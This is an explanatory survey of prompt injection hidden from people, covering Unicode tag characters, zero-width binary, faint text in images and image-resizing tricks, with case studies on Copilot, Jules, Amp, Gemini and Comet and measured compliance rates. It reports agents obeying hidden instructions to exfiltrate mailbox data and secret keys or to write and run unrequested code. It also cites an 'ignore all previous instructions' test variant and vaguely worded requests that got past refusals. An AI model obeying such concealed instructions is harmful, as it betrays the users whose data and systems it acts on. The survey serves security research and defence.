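Some chatbots have acted on text written in tag characters. In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that invisible instructions in pasted text could make ChatGPT create an image. Nobody had designed ChatGPT to read tag characters as letters, and explanations of why it could are still partly conjecture.

In *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Embrace The Red about Goodside's discovery, Rehberger suggests that the training data contained tag characters and that tokenizers can handle them as a result. A byte-based tokenizer can handle tag characters it has never seen, so the explanation needs only the claim about training data. That claim is plausible, though Rehberger offers no direct evidence from training data. Li and colleagues rebuilt six pipelines that developers have used to clean web text for training. Five removed none of the 130 invisible characters,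 and the sixth removed seven, none of which was a tag character. Tag characters on a web page could therefore have reached the training data of many models.

Models' ability to read tag characters can't come entirely from flag emoji, the obvious source of these characters on the web. The codes for England, Scotland and Wales together use only nine different letters. A model that had seen tag characters only in those flags would have to work out the other 17 letters, along with capitals and punctuation.

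The regular layout of the tag block might help a model read the hidden text. In UTF-8, every tag letter begins with the same three bytes, F3 A0 81, and the last byte equals the letter's ASCII value plus 40 in hexadecimal, so H ends in 88 and i in A9. If the tokenizer keeps that last byte as a separate token, the hidden text is effectively a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter always becomes the same symbol. Models may be able to solve it from a few known letters and their general knowledge of English. This, too, is conjecture, but it could be tested by checking whether a model makes more mistakes on letters that don't appear in the three flag codes.

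Binary encodings take more steps to read, because the model has to divide the characters into groups of eight and convert each group to a letter. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red that many models interpret tag characters as instructions without help, while the other encodings may need a prompt that explains them or a tool that decodes them. When he asked ChatGPT and Grok to write text in Sneaky Bits, the results were mixed without tools, but ChatGPT 4.5 succeeded when it could run code. Graves also observed that models with access to Python often wrote a short program to decode the hidden text. A model can do this without prior familiarity with invisible characters, but it has to detect them, or receive a hint that they are there, and then attempt to decode them.

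Graves also found that OpenAI's models were better at decoding zero-width binary, while Anthropic's were mostly better at decoding tag characters. He suggests that each company's tokenizer may keep one kind of character distinct and merge the other, but he didn't inspect the tokenizers. Li and colleagues' token counts give little support to this idea for OpenAI, because the GPT-4 and GPT-4o tokenizers added at least one token for every invisible character tested. Those tests inserted one character at a time, so they can't rule out merging in a long run of tag characters. Differences in training data could explain the pattern just as well.

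## Tests of invisible Unicode instructions on AI systems

On 11 January 2024, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, published a demonstration in which an instruction written in tag characters made ChatGPT call DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Goodside had prepared the text himself, but a post on Cisco's blog explains how the same technique could reach a stranger. Many websites and code repositories let people share prompts, and someone who copies one cannot see any tag characters in it. Pasting the prompt into a chatbot would deliver the hidden instruction too. The post adds that another user soon found that Grok, the chatbot on Twitter, also read tag characters. There was little evidence at the time that anyone except researchers was using the technique.

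The ChatGPT web app stopped processing hidden Unicode characters before OpenAI's API did, according to Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica. The API accepted them until shortly before October 2024, so developers who built on it had to filter the characters themselves until then.

Models can also write tag characters. Rehberger built a custom version of ChatGPT that turned whatever a user typed into invisible text and printed it between the words START and END. In Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, he uses the term "ASCII smuggling" for both writing and reading such messages. An attacker can therefore use tag characters to hide instructions in a model's input or stolen data in its output.

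### Stolen data in a Copilot link

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, published in August 2024, describes how Rehberger used tag characters to hide stolen data in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient asks Copilot about that email, Copilot follows the instructions and searches the mailbox for another message. In Rehberger's demonstrations, it found sales figures and Slack login codes.

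Copilot then used invisible tag characters to add what it had found to the end of a web address, which it showed as a link. The link looked ordinary to the user, but clicking it sent the full address, including the invisible characters, to the attacker's server, where the attacker could decode them.

The instructions in Rehberger's email were readable, although he noted that white text or tag characters could have hidden them. The email also contained a worked example of text encoded in tag characters for Copilot to imitate. The demonstration shows that Copilot could use the encoding after seeing an example, but not whether it could have done so without one.

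The attack needed the user to click a link because Microsoft had already blocked an easier method, in which Bing Chat loaded images automatically and so sent data to an attacker's server without the user doing anything. Hiding the data in the link's address helped because a user who noticed a login code there might not have clicked.

Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and the company closed the report the next day as low severity. It opened a case in February, after he had demonstrated the whole attack. By July his demonstrations no longer worked, apparently because Copilot had stopped displaying links. Microsoft did not answer when he asked what it had changed.

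Candid.Technology reports that Microsoft began stripping hidden characters from users' input to Copilot only in late September 2024. If both accounts are right, Microsoft first blocked the route for sending data out and dealt with the hidden characters later. Stripping them from input would not have stopped Copilot from writing invisible text in its answers, which is why Rehberger advised developers to filter both input and output.

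### Hidden tasks for coding agents

In August 2025 Rehberger again tested hidden instructions, this time on Jules, Google's agent for writing and running code. Jules can take its tasks from issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on the code-hosting site GitHub. For Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, he posted an issue with a visible request to add a harmless comment to a program. In the same issue, he used tag characters to hide instructions to add a function that printed a short message, then compile and test the result.

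Jules drew up a plan, which the system approved automatically, and then added the function, compiled the program and ran it. Rehberger calls the function a backdoor. The function did nothing harmful, but the test shows that someone who could post an issue could get Jules to write and run unrequested code.

He got the same result through a newer feature that assigns an issue to Jules when a user tags it. The feature copied the issue's text, including the invisible characters, into Jules. The Jules interface didn't display them either, but the plan listed the extra function and the command to run the code. A user who read the plan before the work began could have noticed both.

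Rehberger had told Google in February 2024 that Gemini models responded to invisible instructions, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug. He writes that the release of Gemini 2.5 in 2025 made the attack much more reliable, though still not certain to work. He reported the Jules case in May 2025, and the attack still worked in mid-August, after Jules had left its test phase.

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had the same weakness, with more serious results. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in tag characters made the agent look up a secret key stored on the user's computer, put it in a web address as ordinary text and request that address. The request sent the key to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

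Concealment alone was apparently not enough in the Amp test. Rehberger found that the attack was considerably more reliable when a short visible phrase before the hidden text told the agent to act at once. He also had to word the hidden request vaguely, because models often refused when he asked them outright to put a key in a web address.

Rehberger reported the problem to Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025. The company quickly fixed it, as far as he could tell, by cleaning the input. He didn't know which model Amp used but assumed it was Claude or Gemini, because both were good at reading tag characters. He had reported the behaviour to all the major model companies, to most of them at least 16 months earlier, and only OpenAI seemed to have dealt with it in the model or its API. Other developers who built products on these models each had to find and fix the problem themselves.

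### Gemini's calendar

In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested how several assistants handled invisible text. In one test, described by Cyber Security News, the visible prompt asked for five random words and the hidden text told the model to print the company's name instead. Gemini printed "FireTail". Grok and DeepSeek were also vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* groups the assistants the same way.

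Markopoulos also tried the technique in Google Calendar, which Gemini can read. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which he wrote as vict0ni, describes an invitation whose title appeared in the calendar as "Meeting" but which Gemini read as "Meeting. It is optional." A longer hidden text made Gemini name Barack Obama as the organiser and give a different location and link. The recipient didn't have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read it as soon as it appeared in the calendar.

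The short title contained false information but no instruction, so it shows only that Gemini could read tag characters, not that it would obey instructions written in them. The longer text also contained instructions to leave out one attendee's address and mention another in its place.

FireTail reported its findings to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works only by deceiving a person. That reasonably describes a false meeting title, which a person still has to believe and act on. But it doesn't describe what happened with Jules, which was built on Gemini models and had run hidden code a month earlier without anyone being deceived into approving it.

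A follow-up test used instructions hidden behind an emoji. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports that the method worked on Gemini on the first attempt and on Grok on the second, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. DeepSeek had followed instructions written in tag characters in the earlier test, so a system that is vulnerable to one invisible encoding may not be vulnerable to another.

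### Measuring compliance: Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA* measured how often models obey invisible text. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and an unrelated hidden answer. He inserted an invisible instruction between the first and second words of each question, telling the model to reply with the hidden answer. He counted a response as compliant only if it gave the hidden answer alone, and recorded responses that gave both answers separately.

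He encoded the instructions in two ways, as zero-width binary and as tag characters, and tested each encoding with four levels of help:

- no hint that the question contained anything unusual;
- a note in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, that certain code points were present and encoded a hidden instruction;
- complete rules for decoding them;
- the same complete rules, but with hidden text that told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

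Adding a control version with no hidden text made nine versions of each of the 30 questions, or 270 cases. Graves ran them on three Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, with and without a tool for running Python code. Most combinations of model, tool setting and version had 90 answers, three for each question. Some had extra runs from the pilot stage, which brought the total to 8,308 outputs.

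The table gives compliance rates averaged over all the hint levels. The two columns for encodings also combine the results with and without Python.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Zero-width binary | Tag characters | Figure in Graves's overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% | 30.1% |
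| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Graves labels the ranking in the last column as results with tools, but the figures don't match his results with Python. Sonnet 4, for example, has 47.4% in the ranking and 71.2% in the table of tool results. The ranking figures are close to the average of the rates with and without Python, and exactly equal to it for Haiku 4.5, so they almost certainly combine both conditions. The models are in the same order in both sets of figures.

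Python made a large difference because a short program could do the decoding that a model otherwise had to do itself as it processed the text.

#### Differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

GPT-5.2 followed instructions hidden in zero-width text in 69% to 70% of cases when it had Python and either a note about the code points or the full decoding rules. It almost never followed instructions hidden in tag characters, even with the same help. Claude Opus 4 complied more often with tag-character instructions (100%) than with zero-width ones (48% to 68%).

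Rehberger observed that OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach the model. This would explain the OpenAI results more simply than the tokenizer differences Graves proposed, though Graves did not test whether the characters arrived. GPT-5.2 could evidently write a decoder, because it wrote one for zero-width text, which is harder to decode than tag characters. But if the tag characters were removed, it could not have decoded them, even with Python, and the near-zero figure reflects OpenAI's filter more than the model's ability to read the text.

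The Claude results suggest a similar difference between a model and the product built on it. FireTail found that the Claude assistant resisted tag characters, but in Graves's tests through the programming interface, Claude models often decoded them. Anthropic may filter the characters in its chatbot but not in the interface, as OpenAI once did. The hints and the Python tool could also explain some of the gap.

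#### What the wording of the instruction changed

Graves also compared a plain hidden instruction with one that told the model to ignore everything before it. With the more aggressive wording, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% in Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% in Sonnet 4. He suggests that Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 had been trained to resist such language, while it may have made Sonnet 4 more likely to comply.

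The comparison isn't fair, because the aggressive wording always came with the full decoding rules, whereas the figures for the plain wording average over three levels of help, including no hint. Sonnet 4's increase may therefore come from the better hints. The decreases for Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 are more convincing, since both models complied less often despite more help.

#### Results without hints

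Compliance was much lower without hints. Those results matter most for an outsider who hides text in a web page or an email, because that attacker normally can't edit the developer's system prompt to add hints. With neither hints nor Python, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time, equivalent to one hidden answer in 90. With Python but no hints, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. Without hints, models that could easily decode the text mostly didn't look for it.

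Graves therefore uses the results with hints to measure what models can decode, and those without hints to measure how likely they are to do it unprompted. The high rates could still apply to systems where an outsider controls part of the model's instructions, for example by supplying the description of a tool the agent uses.

Rehberger's demonstrations suggest that an outsider may be able to do more than Graves's test allowed, which did not include cues placed in the content itself. The email to Copilot included an example of the encoding, and the attack on Amp used a visible phrase to draw the agent's attention to what followed. Neither required access to the system prompt. A visible cue makes the attack less concealed, but a short, ordinary one might not alarm a reader.

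Graves tested no Google models, so the low rates could be correct even if Gemini follows tag characters quite reliably, as Rehberger claims. The tasks also differed. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* the hidden instruction contradicted the user's question, and a model that detected it still had a good reason to answer the question. In the Jules test the hidden text was a request for more programming, and the agent had already been told to carry out the requests in the issue.

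The grading adds some uncertainty. On control questions with no hidden text, models scored only 62% to 90%, and Haiku 4.5 fell from 82% to 62% when it had Python. Graves attributes the fall to long answers that his automatic word matching misjudged. The word matching could also have missed some compliant answers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.1% and 71.2%.

#### Newer models

Success rates for tag characters are hard to find for the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released. The closest evidence concerns HTML comments, another form of concealment. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected 43 real attacks from GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, and replayed them offline on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, but none after the researchers removed HTML comments from the text.

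HTML comments consist of ordinary letters, so the models in that test had nothing to decode. The result shows that some models still follow instructions hidden from people, but it can't replace a repeat of *Reverse CAPTCHA* on the same models. A company could improve its results there by training its models to ignore decoded instructions or by filtering the characters, but only the training would help against a new set of invisible characters.

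### Tag characters in phishing emails

The first large-scale criminal use of tag characters to attract wide notice was to help phishing emails evade detection, not to instruct AI systems. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft's researchers found it while looking for hidden prompts in email. Their detection rule matched any message containing tag characters, but the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales set off false alarms, so they excluded those.

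On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, most of them offers of business loans and credit sent from about 150 newly invented company domains. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service. They sent almost nothing at weekends and kept using tag characters heavily until mid-May.

The researchers examined a sample and found no instructions for an AI assistant. The senders had inserted one invisible character, the tag version of a space, into words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter searching for the exact word would miss it. The extra character could also split the word into unfamiliar tokens and cause a machine-learning filter to misclassify the message. The use of a tag character was new, but spammers have long broken up words with zero-width spaces for the same purpose.

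The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concludes that the attempt to evade email filters with invisible characters failed. Microsoft reports that more than 99% of the messages triggered protections that didn't depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links. That is good evidence about Microsoft's filters, but other mail services may have fared worse. ActiveCampaign says its moderation system gives the same result with or without the invisible characters.

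The Next Web also points out that Microsoft gives two dates for the campaign's busiest day, 11 and 26 February. The dates are consistent, because the earlier one comes from a chart that covers only a week on either side of the campaign's start. The highest count was 2.37 million messages, on 26 February.

The rule's earlier results roughly indicate how common hidden prompts in tag characters were in ordinary email. Microsoft found that before the campaign began, with the flags excluded, the matches came mostly from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages. The rule covered only tag characters, so it would have missed a prompt in white text or zero-width binary.

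## Faint text inside images

If the letters in an image differ from their background by only a shade or two, a person may see a blank area where a vision-language model can read a sentence. A screenshot of a web page captures this faint text because it is part of the pixels, but does not capture tag characters or white text on a white page.

Public demonstrations of this kind of attack date from October 2023, just after OpenAI introduced GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collects three early examples, two of which used text that anyone could read. Meet Patel's image contained an instruction to stop describing it and say hello, which the model did. Johann Rehberger put instructions in a cartoon robot's speech bubbles, and GPT-4V sent a summary of the user's private conversation to his server.

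In the third attack, Riley Goodside, who later discovered that ChatGPT could follow tag characters, uploaded what looked like an empty white square and asked GPT-4V what was written on it. The model answered that it didn't know and mentioned a 10% off sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain. The square contained instructions to give that answer, written in off-white letters. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* compares the letters to a watermark and reports that Daniel Feldman used a similar method on a résumé.

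Nothing visible in the square suggested Sephora, so GPT-4V must have read the hidden words. But Goodside showed only one exchange, and his question invited the model to look for text. Willison writes that the square "appears" blank, while The Decoder states as fact that people can't see the text, though neither mentions a test of this.

### How pixels become input

An image file usually describes each pixel with three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so black is (0, 0, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255). Software first resizes the image to suit the model, and attackers can exploit this step too. A vision encoder then converts the pixels into lists of numbers called embeddings, typically one list for each small square of the image. Zhu (2025) explains in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* that the model processes these alongside the embeddings of the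 user's words. The model learns during training to connect patterns of pixels with language, so it can read a word in an image without a separate OCR program.

Off-white text, (250, 250, 250), on a pure white background differs from it by 5 in each colour value, about 2% of the scale. A person may miss the text on a screen, especially in a bright room. The encoder works directly from the pixel values, where the letters have sharp edges against a perfectly even background. If training has made the encoder sensitive to such edges, this small difference is enough for it to read the text.

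The background matters as much as the size of the difference. On plain white, every pixel that isn't white belongs to a letter. In a photograph of grass, neighbouring pixels often differ by far more than 5, and that variation can hide letters equally close in colour to their surroundings.

Models can also fail to read text that is too faint. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), Ide, Yamada and colleagues showed four small open models single words at different levels of contrast. Accuracy rose steeply over a narrow range of contrast, and that range depended on the model and the font size. Text in a shade that one model can read may therefore be illegible to another.

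People can also read some text better than models can. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that leading models did much worse on distorted text that people read easily. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested both people and models, and found that models read only one of two overlapping pieces of text that people can tell apart. The studies of faint instructions described below did not test human observers, so their claims of invisibility rest on the researchers' own judgement.

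### Near-white, near-black and transparent text

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested how well models read instructions that are hard for people to see. They concealed the text in three ways:

- letters at 25% opacity, so that three-quarters of the background colour showed through;
- near-black letters, (5, 5, 5), on black;
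- near-white letters, (250, 250, 250), on white.

Each model had to output only the instruction in the image, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the text exactly. Most models still did well, particularly with the near-black and near-white letters. Those letters were closer in colour to their background than the transparent ones, but the background was a solid colour, which probably made them easier to pick out.

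This test measured whether the models could read the text, and the researchers told them in the question that there was an instruction to find. In a separate test, the researchers measured whether models obeyed text at four levels of opacity. They asked ordinary questions about the type, colour, number or size of objects in a picture, while text in the picture told the model to answer only "sorry". The table gives the attack success rates for four of the open models.

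| Model | 25% opacity | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.0% | 73.5% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-72B | 24.7% | 45.7% | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| Ovis2-16B | 18.4% | 30.6% | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 5.1% | 11.6% | 18.0% | 25.1% |

Fading the text to 25% opacity cut the success rate by roughly half in the two best cases for the attacker, and by four-fifths in InternVL. The researchers give no success rates for near-black and near-white text. Their evidence that models obey it consists of example pictures in which image generators' output still changed to match the hidden instruction.

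A model that can read an instruction may still not follow it. Three LLaVA models with 7 to 34 billion parameters never gave the "sorry" answer at any opacity, although Cheng and colleagues found that smaller models were generally good at detecting the text. Every model Zhu tried could report the text written across a picture of a tiger, but only the largest followed an instruction to say hello instead of describing the animal. Following instructions in an image seems to depend on general skill at following instructions, which tends to grow with a model's size. Size isn't the only factor, though, because the 78-billion-parameter InternVL followed the instruction less often than the 38-billion one.

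Telling the model in the user's question to ignore text in the image helped only partly. With fully opaque text, this instruction lowered the "sorry" rate from 60.0% to 12.0% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The three kinds of concealed text that Cheng and colleagues describe as nearly imperceptible are probably not equally hard to see. Black letters at 25% opacity on white appear light grey, (191, 191, 191), and most people could read them at a normal size. On a standard screen, near-white letters give off about 4% less light than the white around them, and someone looking closely might notice them if they were large. Near-black letters emit less than 0.2% of the light of a white area, so reflections from the room could easily hide them. The same file could therefore go unnoticed on a laptop by a window but look suspicious on a good monitor in a dark office.

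### Blending text into photographs

Most photographs have no pure white or black area large enough for a sentence, so an attacker has to match the text to the colours already there. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They hid text instructing GPT-4-turbo to output a meaningless string of letters instead of describing the picture.

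Their program looked for a large, even region, such as a pavement, and calculated its average colour. It then set the text colour by adding a fixed number, the offset, to each of the three colour values:

text colour = average background colour + offset

If the background averages (37, 36, 39), an offset of 20 gives letters coloured (57, 56, 59). A larger offset makes the text stand out more, and at an offset of 0 the text matches the region's average colour. With the most effective wording, the attack succeeded in 64% of trials at an offset of 20, 52% at 15 and 18% at 0.

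Text with no offset probably worked because a real pavement isn't one colour. Its pixels vary around the average, while every pixel in the letters is identical, so the letters remain as flat shapes in a textured surface.

Two other ways of colouring the text support this explanation, because the model acted on the text less often when its colouring followed the picture more closely. When the program matched each letter to the patch directly behind it, the success rate peaked at 19% with the text in a single region and 25% with it spread over several. When the program instead shifted each background pixel slightly, so the texture continued through the letters, the rate never exceeded 10%.

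The attack also failed when the text was too small. In an earlier test with bright purple text that was not concealed, the best prompts succeeded in 38% of trials at a font scale of 0.30, 10% at 0.20 and none at 0.10. Shrinking the text to make it less noticeable can therefore also prevent the model from reading it.

Wording also affected the success rate. At an offset of 20, a prompt that repeated its demand several times succeeded in 41% of trials. Adding a phrase that told the model to ignore the specific objects in the picture raised this to 64%, with no change in colour or position. Some of the failures at low contrast may therefore come from weak instructions rather than the model's inability to detect them.

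Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that attackers must make the text more visible to make the attack more reliable. Their attacks did succeed less often at lower contrast, but they measured visibility only indirectly, for example by calculating how much the text changed the pixels, and did not show the pictures to independent observers. The offset is also a poor guide to what people see. On a standard screen, an offset of 20 more than doubles the light from the letters on the dark background in the example above, but adds only about a quarter on a light grey background of (200, 200, 200).

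The researchers also made the attack easier by sending each image without any question or instruction from a user, so the hidden text had no other request to compete with. GPT-4-turbo was already an old model when the study appeared in March 2026, and the results may not apply to newer ones.

### Faint words against optimised pixels

An attacker can also alter an image without adding words. Gradient-based attacks calculate how changes to each pixel would affect a model's answer, then adjust the pixels step by step until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Zhu compared this approach with faint text, allowing neither method to change any colour value by more than a set limit.

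He used 500 photographs from a collection of cat and dog pictures and asked LLaVA-NeXT-72B to choose each animal's breed from four options. The faint text told the model to name a particular wrong breed. His program placed the text where the colour was most even and changed the pixel values in each letter by the maximum allowed. It sometimes repeated the sentence in several places in the picture.

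Calculating gradients for such a large model would have taken too much computing power, so Zhu ran the gradient-based attacks on smaller models and then tested the altered images on the target. The table shows how often the best version of each attack made the target model name the chosen wrong breed.

| Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | Faint text | Best transferred gradient attack |
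|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Zhu let the transferred attacks in the table alter the image after the model's own software had prepared it, an advantage the text did not have. When he restricted them to altering the original file, their success rate was at most 5.4%. The model picked a wrong breed for 9% of unaltered pictures. If those errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would have picked the attacker's chosen breed about 3% of the time without any attack, so the restricted attacks achieved very little.

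Faint text had an advantage when attacks were transferred from one model to another, because different models learn to read the same alphabet, while a pattern optimised for one model's internal calculations may have no effect on another. The experiment doesn't show how faint text would compare with a gradient-based attack calculated directly on the target model.

Repeating the sentence helped up to a point. At a limit of 8, using eight copies instead of one raised the rate from 26.6% to 37.6%. At a limit of 16, four copies did slightly better than eight, and Zhu suggests that too many copies interfere with one another.

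Zhu's success rates are well above the 10% that Nagaraja and colleagues got when they shifted background pixels in a similar way. But the two studies used different models and pictures, Zhu's instruction was much shorter, and his model only had to pick one of four answers. He also reports the best result from five type sizes, which makes the attack look stronger.

Zhu calls the attack covert enough to escape human detection, but he reports no test with observers. His example of hard-to-notice text uses the limit of 8, at which the attack succeeded in at most 37.6% of cases. Higher success rates required changes two or four times as large, which people would be more likely to spot.

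### Newer models with a competing task

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question about its contents. They added a line of text at the top of each document to make the model call a software tool the user hadn't asked for, so the added text had to compete with a real request. An attempt counted only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details, which is a much stricter test than getting a model to say "sorry" or name the wrong dog.

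Instructions written in plain language succeeded in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When another AI model repeatedly revised the text in response to the target's answers, the rates rose to 47%, 47% and 85%. Three gradient-based attacks transferred from other models succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, consistent with Zhu's results on an older model.

That line of text was designed to look plausible in the document rather than to be invisible, so these rates don't show how often faint text would work on the same models. The attacker also needed many attempts to find effective wording, and repeated attempts are harder to make against a stranger's private assistant. Text tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 and reused on other models succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

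### Screenshots in the Comet browser

Faint text can reach an assistant through a screenshot, without the user uploading a file. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the browser's assistant about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack in which a web page contained an image with faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant treated the hidden text as commands and used its browser tools to carry them out.

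The colours may have helped to hide the text. People rely mainly on differences in brightness to see fine detail, so thin letters can be hard to read if they are about as bright as their background, even if they are a different colour. Software receives separate red, green and blue values and can use a difference in any of them.

Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR to extract the text but couldn't confirm it, because the browser's code isn't public. If they were right, the language model received the faint words as ordinary text, with no sign that they had been almost invisible on the page. The browser also didn't separate the extracted text from the user's question. Because such an assistant acts through the user's logged-in accounts, an injected command could reach their email or bank account.

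They reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Their timeline lists no fix. They demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate, and they called the text imperceptible without reporting a test on users. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but that doesn't make the demonstration less credible.

An instruction in an image doesn't have to be faint if nobody opens the file. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes GhostCommit, an attack on coding agents that relied on reviewers reading the code and skipping the attached picture.

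## Instructions revealed by resizing an image or carried by altered pixels

Faint text is present in the original picture, so anyone who raises the contrast can find it. An attacker can also make a picture whose words become legible only when an AI system's software shrinks it. The gradient-based attacks that Zhu compared with faint text push a model towards a chosen answer by altering pixels, without any words.

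### How shrinking can change a picture

Many AI systems shrink large images before a model receives them, mainly to save computing power. The software calculates each pixel of the small image as a weighted sum of pixels from the large one:

output pixel = (weight 1 × pixel 1) + (weight 2 × pixel 2) + …

The weights add up to 1, and the resizing method determines them. The software repeats the calculation for red, green and blue.

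Nearest neighbour, the simplest resizing method, copies each pixel of the new image from a single pixel of the original and ignores those around it. When it shrinks an image from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 256 × 256, it keeps one pixel from every 4 × 4 block, or 6.25% of the original. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can replace them with a picture of a written instruction. The model then receives only the instruction, while a person looking at the original sees mostly the unchanged 93.75%.

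The replaced pixels still leave a trace in the original image. If the hidden message is black on white, the letters and their background differ in brightness by 255 in the small image. In the original, each replaced pixel is only a sixteenth of its block, so the average difference is about 16. From a normal distance, a person sees at most faint text, with a sixteenth of the contrast it has in the image the model receives.

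Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, blend several pixels to produce each output pixel. In their basic forms, bilinear uses the four pixels nearest to each sampling point and bicubic uses 16. Many combinations of changes would therefore produce the same small image, and the attacker wants the least noticeable one. Neighbouring groups of pixels can also overlap, in which case a change that corrects one output pixel alters the next. Every value also has to stay between 0 and 255. The attacker's program therefore has to calculate the changes to many pixels together.

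The table shows the smallest changes to input pixels, measured by the sum of their squares, that raise one output pixel by 100 when an image is shrunk fourfold. The bicubic row uses the weights in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library.

| Method | Changes within the 4 × 4 block | Change in the block's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | One pixel up by 100 | 6 |
| Bilinear | Four middle pixels up by 100 | 25 |
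| Bicubic | Four middle pixels up by 68, eight edge pixels down by 11, four corners up by 2 | 12 |
| Plain average of the block | All 16 pixels up by 100 | 100 |

The edge pixels' values go down in the bicubic row because their weights are slightly negative, so darkening them brightens the output. In the last row, every pixel counts equally, so the attacker can't change the small image without changing the large one just as much. Some resizing libraries resist the attack because they come close to this equal weighting by using a wider group of pixels as the reduction gets larger, a step called anti-aliasing.

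### From wolves to written commands

Xiao and colleagues presented the first of these attacks at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019, in a paper on "camouflage attacks". They targeted image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. El lado del mal's *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026) describes an example in which a picture of sheep becomes a white wolf when software shrinks it, so the classifier would report a wolf where a person would see sheep.

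*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) summarises this early work. Xiao's team showed that the attack worked on OpenCV's standard resizing methods and on commercial cloud services whose code they couldn't inspect. In 2020 Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to the way resizing combines weighted averaging with sampling. If the software averages over a small area but takes its samples far apart, most pixels never affect the result, so an attacker can control it by changing the few that do.

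Older classifiers often accepted only one image size, so every picture had to be resized. Many newer models are more flexible, but the applications built around them may still resize images to meet a size limit. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes how the security company Trail of Bits used this resizing to deliver prompt injections in August 2025.

The researchers first had to find out how each product resized images. Libraries that implement the same resizing method can differ in anti-aliasing, the exact position of the sampling points and their bugs. The researchers therefore sent test images containing checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes, slanted edges and moiré patterns (false ripples that appear when fine patterns overlap). Each resizer distorts these images in its own way, for example by blurring an edge, adding a halo beside it or shifting its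 colours. The distortions were usually enough to identify both the method and the library.

They then made the images with Anamorpher, a tool they released as open source, which supports nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. For bicubic resizing, it starts with a picture that has large dark areas and slightly brightens the pixels with the greatest weight in the resizing calculation, so that parts of those areas turn red in the small image. It leaves the shapes of the letters mostly unchanged, so they appear in black on the red background. AI Tinkerers' *Anamorpher*, which announces a demonstration by one of its developers, says that zooming in on the original reveals the altered pixels.

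Trail of Bits reports successful attacks on six products or ways of using them:

- Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line;
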